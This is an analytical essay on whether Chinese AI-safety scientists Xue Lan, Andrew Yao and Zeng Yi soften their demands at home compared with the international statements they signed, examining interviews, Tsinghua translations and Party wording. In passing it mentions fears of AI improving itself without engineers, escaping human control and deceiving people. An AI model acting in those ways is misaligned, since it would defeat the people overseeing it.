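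Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the broadest demand, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to MIRI. Signatures on open letters need checking, since pranksters added Xi Jinping's name to an early version of this one. In May 2023 Zeng signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also signed the IDAIS statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice.

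In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records. Zeng gave a similar reason for caution on Senator Sanders's panel the following April, saying that nobody had scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough, or a practical method for doing so.

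### Xue, Yao and Zeng at home

| Person | Signed with foreign colleagues | Said or published in China | Language of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Registration of large training runs, auditors inside laboratories, power to halt development | AI must not reach a stage where it improves itself without engineers | Asked for "tolerant and prudent" regulation of AI agents |
| Andrew Yao | The same, and later legally required delays before release | People will be "eliminated" if they do nothing | Good governance will bring people better lives and give Shanghai a leading role |
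| Zeng Yi | A pause in training, red lines, verification | Safety should come first with superintelligence | A report he co-led cites "balanced development and safety" and criticises export controls |

Xue gave his warning about self-improvement in a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. It is close to the first red line he had signed in Beijing two years earlier, so he was willing to repeat that warning in the newspaper. The published interview does not include the preventive measures he had also endorsed in Beijing, such as registering training runs or auditing national rules. He may have thought them unsuitable for People's Daily, but the interviewer may not have asked about them, or the editors may have cut his answer.

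Xue's concern with human control also predates the joint statements. Singer and colleagues note that in 2021 he chaired an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology when it published ethical norms calling for AI always to remain under human control. He evidently didn't get the idea from Western co-authors in 2023. The norms also show how little a scholar's view differs from the state's when the scholar helps write policy.

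Of the three, Yao least fits the description of someone who speaks cautiously at home. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. The Beijing statement had said only that unsafe AI "may" pose catastrophic or existential risks. The conference draws many foreigners, so his audience was mixed, but it is a Chinese government event.

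Few other scholars could assume they had the same freedom. Yao is the only Turing Award winner in China, and the month before the speech Xi had sent him a public letter praising his scientific work.

Yao was more reassuring the following year. He said that nobody could predict how AI would change society but that people worldwide could live better if safety governance worked, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. He added that Shanghai could attract foreign experts and become one of the world's most important centres for it. This gives city officials a reason to support AI safety even if they have never worried about extinction. Like the Party's doctrine, it appeals to development, but at a more local level.

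Zeng's case shows that the host of a document can matter more than its language. In late 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led an English-language report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation that the Chinese government launched. In it, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe China as advocating "balanced development and safety", criticise export controls and "technological blockades", and propose a global system centred on the UN. In the Venice text, also in English, Zeng had asked governments to keep safety apart from their competition over AI capabilities.

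Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works at Cambridge, had no reason to fear the Party's disciplinary rules, yet he co-led a report that used the Party's wording a few months after signing the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. In November 2025, according to Beijing Normal University, he and Zeng launched an International Research Network on AI Development and Governance, whose name also puts "development" first. The wording is not a safe guide to Zeng's private beliefs, because Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted it too. The report also had dozens of contributors, including staff from Alibaba, Tencent and state telecommunications companies, and the World Internet Conference supplied part of the writing group.

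Zeng is more direct when he publishes with his own team. In an English-language paper, Zeng, Guan and colleagues at two Beijing institutes argue for red lines that would constrain both advanced AI and the people who build it, to prevent existential risks. In July 2023, Zeng warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. The Global Times, which later attacked Dario Amodei's essay, published the warning in its English edition the next day.

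The Party's pairing of development and security is easier to find in articles that explain official policy. Yao Xu of Fudan University, who signed none of the statements from Oxford to Shanghai, wrote one such article for the state news agency Xinhua in August 2026. It interprets the chair's statement from that year's World AI Conference under four headings, one of which is the balance between development and security, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026).

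### Two translations from Tsinghua

Some of the strongest joint demands are available in Chinese on Tsinghua's own websites. Xue's institute supplied a translation of the *Science* article, printed paragraph by paragraph under the English. It keeps the warning about human extinction and the calls for outside auditors and for spending a third of research budgets on safety. It also keeps the proposal that governments should be ready to stop the development of dangerous systems, though "halt" becomes 暂停, which suggests a temporary stop. The translation includes a passage on AI and "pervasive surveillance" too, so scholars in China can apparently publish a general warning about surveillance, at least in translation and without specifying whose surveillance they mean.

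Other demands are weaker in the Chinese version. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but both are missing from the Chinese, as is auditors' right to work on site. The demand that governments "license" the development of exceptionally capable systems becomes a demand that they "manage" it (管理), which could mean almost anything. At the end, "positive outcomes" becomes 智能向善, "AI for good", a slogan from the Global AI Governance Initiative.

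Political caution could explain these changes, especially the omission of whistleblowers. It doesn't explain the omission of incident reporting very well, since Chinese regulators later asked companies to report serious incidents. The translators also dropped harmless material, such as a remark that legal liability would encourage companies to invest in safety, so they may just have been shortening the text. Anyone who reads English could also find the full demand a few lines above.

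The translation of the London statement is much closer to the original. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published it in May 2026 as *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society"), with the English text below the Chinese. The Chinese version keeps the legal compact, the delayed releases and the special concern about open-weight models. It does not add the Party's pairing of development and security.

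One change does make the text sound more like Chinese policy. In the recommendation that leading countries build "domestic" capacity to evaluate models, the Chinese word for "domestic" is 自主, which Chinese officials also use for technological self-reliance. Another change, from "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, looks like a slip.

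The London signatories made their own development argument, warning that a serious disaster would destroy public trust in AI and waste its benefits, as Chernobyl had crippled the nuclear industry for decades. Lu Chuanying had made much the same claim in Chinese, without the Chernobyl example. Bengio and Russell, who signed the London version, were surely not using Xi's theory of national security as political cover. So a Chinese scholar who says that an accident would set AI back may be repeating Party doctrine or just making a common and sensible argument.

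### What official language does to a claim

*Rightful Resistance in Rural China* (2006), by Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li, describes villagers who had more to lose than these professors. They fought illegal fees and rigged village elections by quoting the central government's own laws and policies at local officials. This worked best when someone higher up wanted the local officials to obey. It also limited what the villagers could ask for, because people who demand that a township follow Beijing's rule on fees have accepted the rule and cannot easily argue that Beijing should not be the one to make it.

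AI advocates are in a similar position when they cite Xi on human control to ask for talks. They can complain that officials have done too little to carry out his instructions, as Xiao did when she criticised Beijing's lack of a public agenda, but they can't use those instructions to argue that independent experts should overrule the Party.

The advocates are insiders without a popular movement behind them. They resemble the people Andrew Mertha calls policy entrepreneurs in *China's Water Warriors* (2008), a study of disputes over dams. Policy entrepreneurs work to change a policy and look for allies inside the state. Opponents of a dam at Dujiangyan, an ancient irrigation system, presented the project as a threat to China's cultural heritage. They won support from officials and journalists, and the government cancelled the dam. At Pubugou, farmers without such allies protested over their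 land and compensation. The authorities suppressed the protests and built the dam.

Singer and colleagues also use the term "policy entrepreneurs" for Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng, who helped to create the China AI Safety and Development Association. In Venice, they had signed a statement asking developers to prove that powerful models were safe, possibly before further training. The association, launched five months later, was narrower in scope and imposed no binding requirements on Chinese developers. Its founding initiative does say, in both Chinese and English, that the international community should be able to stop the distribution and operation of dangerous models, but it doesn't specify which models those are or who should stop them.

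In *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992), Michael Schoenhals gave a more general account of how this narrowing can happen. He argued that the Party exercises power by controlling the form of political language. It prescribes some formulations and forbids others, which limits what people can say and therefore argue. "Equal emphasis on development and security", which sets no point at which development must stop, is a small example.

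None of these books is about AI. Official wording may also be the lesser cause of the narrowing here, because governments in any country usually drop the most demanding parts of a proposal that comes from a scientists' retreat. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, for comparison, governments obtained promises from AI companies to set their own risk thresholds, much less than the *Science* paper called for that month.

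### How outsiders judge the advocates

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in August 2024 that Chinese views on AI safety were changing quickly, as worries about catastrophic risk spread from a few scientists into policy debates. His Carnegie colleagues reached a similar view the next year, after dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. They judged that the scientists' concern was genuine but a minority position in Chinese AI policy. This is the best-researched outside assessment, but it relies partly on interviews by foreigners, and people who want foreign partners have good reason to seem sincere in them.

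Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said on a 2024 podcast from the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, that the Chinese government was interested in AI safety because it wanted social stability and growth, and because it was genuinely concerned about safety, which she thought people often overlooked. On the same podcast, Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, said the organisation had written its long report on Chinese AI safety mainly for foreigners. It hoped to encourage cooperation while experts and policymakers in Britain were debating whether to invite China to the first AI summit. This doesn't make the report wrong, but much of the English-language evidence about Chinese concern comes from people who were trying to get China included in international talks.

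MIRI's 2026 collection has a similar weakness. Most of its quotations come from the UN, Davos, international summits, joint letters, and articles or panels for foreign audiences. They show that Chinese officials and scientists say these things to the world, but not how often they say them to each other. MIRI also dates the founding of China's safety association to June 2025, four months late. The error matters a little because the collection presents Yao's warning that intelligent models "will deceive people" as coming soon after the founding, when he had already been warning about severe risks for well over a year.

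Sceptics can accept that the scientists are sincere. Alex Colville objected that the Party means something different by safety, which could be true even if Yao worries deeply about extinction. A sceptic could add that a professor risks very little by signing. Signing is a harder test for AI companies, because they would have to obey the rules. Zhipu was at first the only Chinese company to join the Seoul commitments. Seventeen companies endorsed the Chinese version in December 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined the Seoul commitments two months later. A better test of the companies' intentions than their signatures would be whether they set thresholds that ever delay a product.

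### Which reading fits best

The need for political cover explains part of the pattern. Xue asked for much less in *People's Daily* than in *Science*, and the Party's pairing of development and security appears in Zeng's report for a Chinese host but not in the IDAIS statements. Yet Yao was blunter in Shanghai than in the texts he signed, and Tsinghua published a full translation of the London demands. Publishing a translation may also offer protection, since it presents the proposal as the view of famous scientists from many countries, but it would be an odd choice for people who wanted to keep their strongest demands from Chinese officials.

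The order of events makes it harder to read the scientists' statements as messages from the state. They proposed detailed red lines on self-improvement and deception in March 2024, more than two years before Xi's first known mention of AI "loss of control", though the Politburo had already called for attention to the risks of artificial general intelligence in April 2023. In London they asked for delays to open models while official policy was still promoting such models. Some of the influence may have run from the scientists to the state. Singer and colleagues suspect that the group behind the safety association was affecting the leadership's thinking by 2025. The government can still find independent voices useful, and its officials kept meeting them.

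Xue, Yao and Zeng say much the same about the dangers of AI to every audience, which suggests that they believe it. Their proposed remedies vary more, so sincere belief explains those less well. Most likely, they fear losing control of AI and adjust their proposals to what each audience might accept. Western scientists who advise governments probably do the same.

Three people are too few to settle the matter, and these three are unusually well protected. The comparison leaves out scholars who were too nervous to sign anything. Joint drafting is a bigger problem, because a signatory accepts a whole text for the sake of the parts he cares about. Safety cases and on-site audits were already familiar in British and American policy debates. If Western colleagues supplied those measures, their absence from Xue's interview may only mean that they were never his priority. An article in Chinese by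 Xue or Yao alone, about who should have the power to stop a training run, would be much better evidence.
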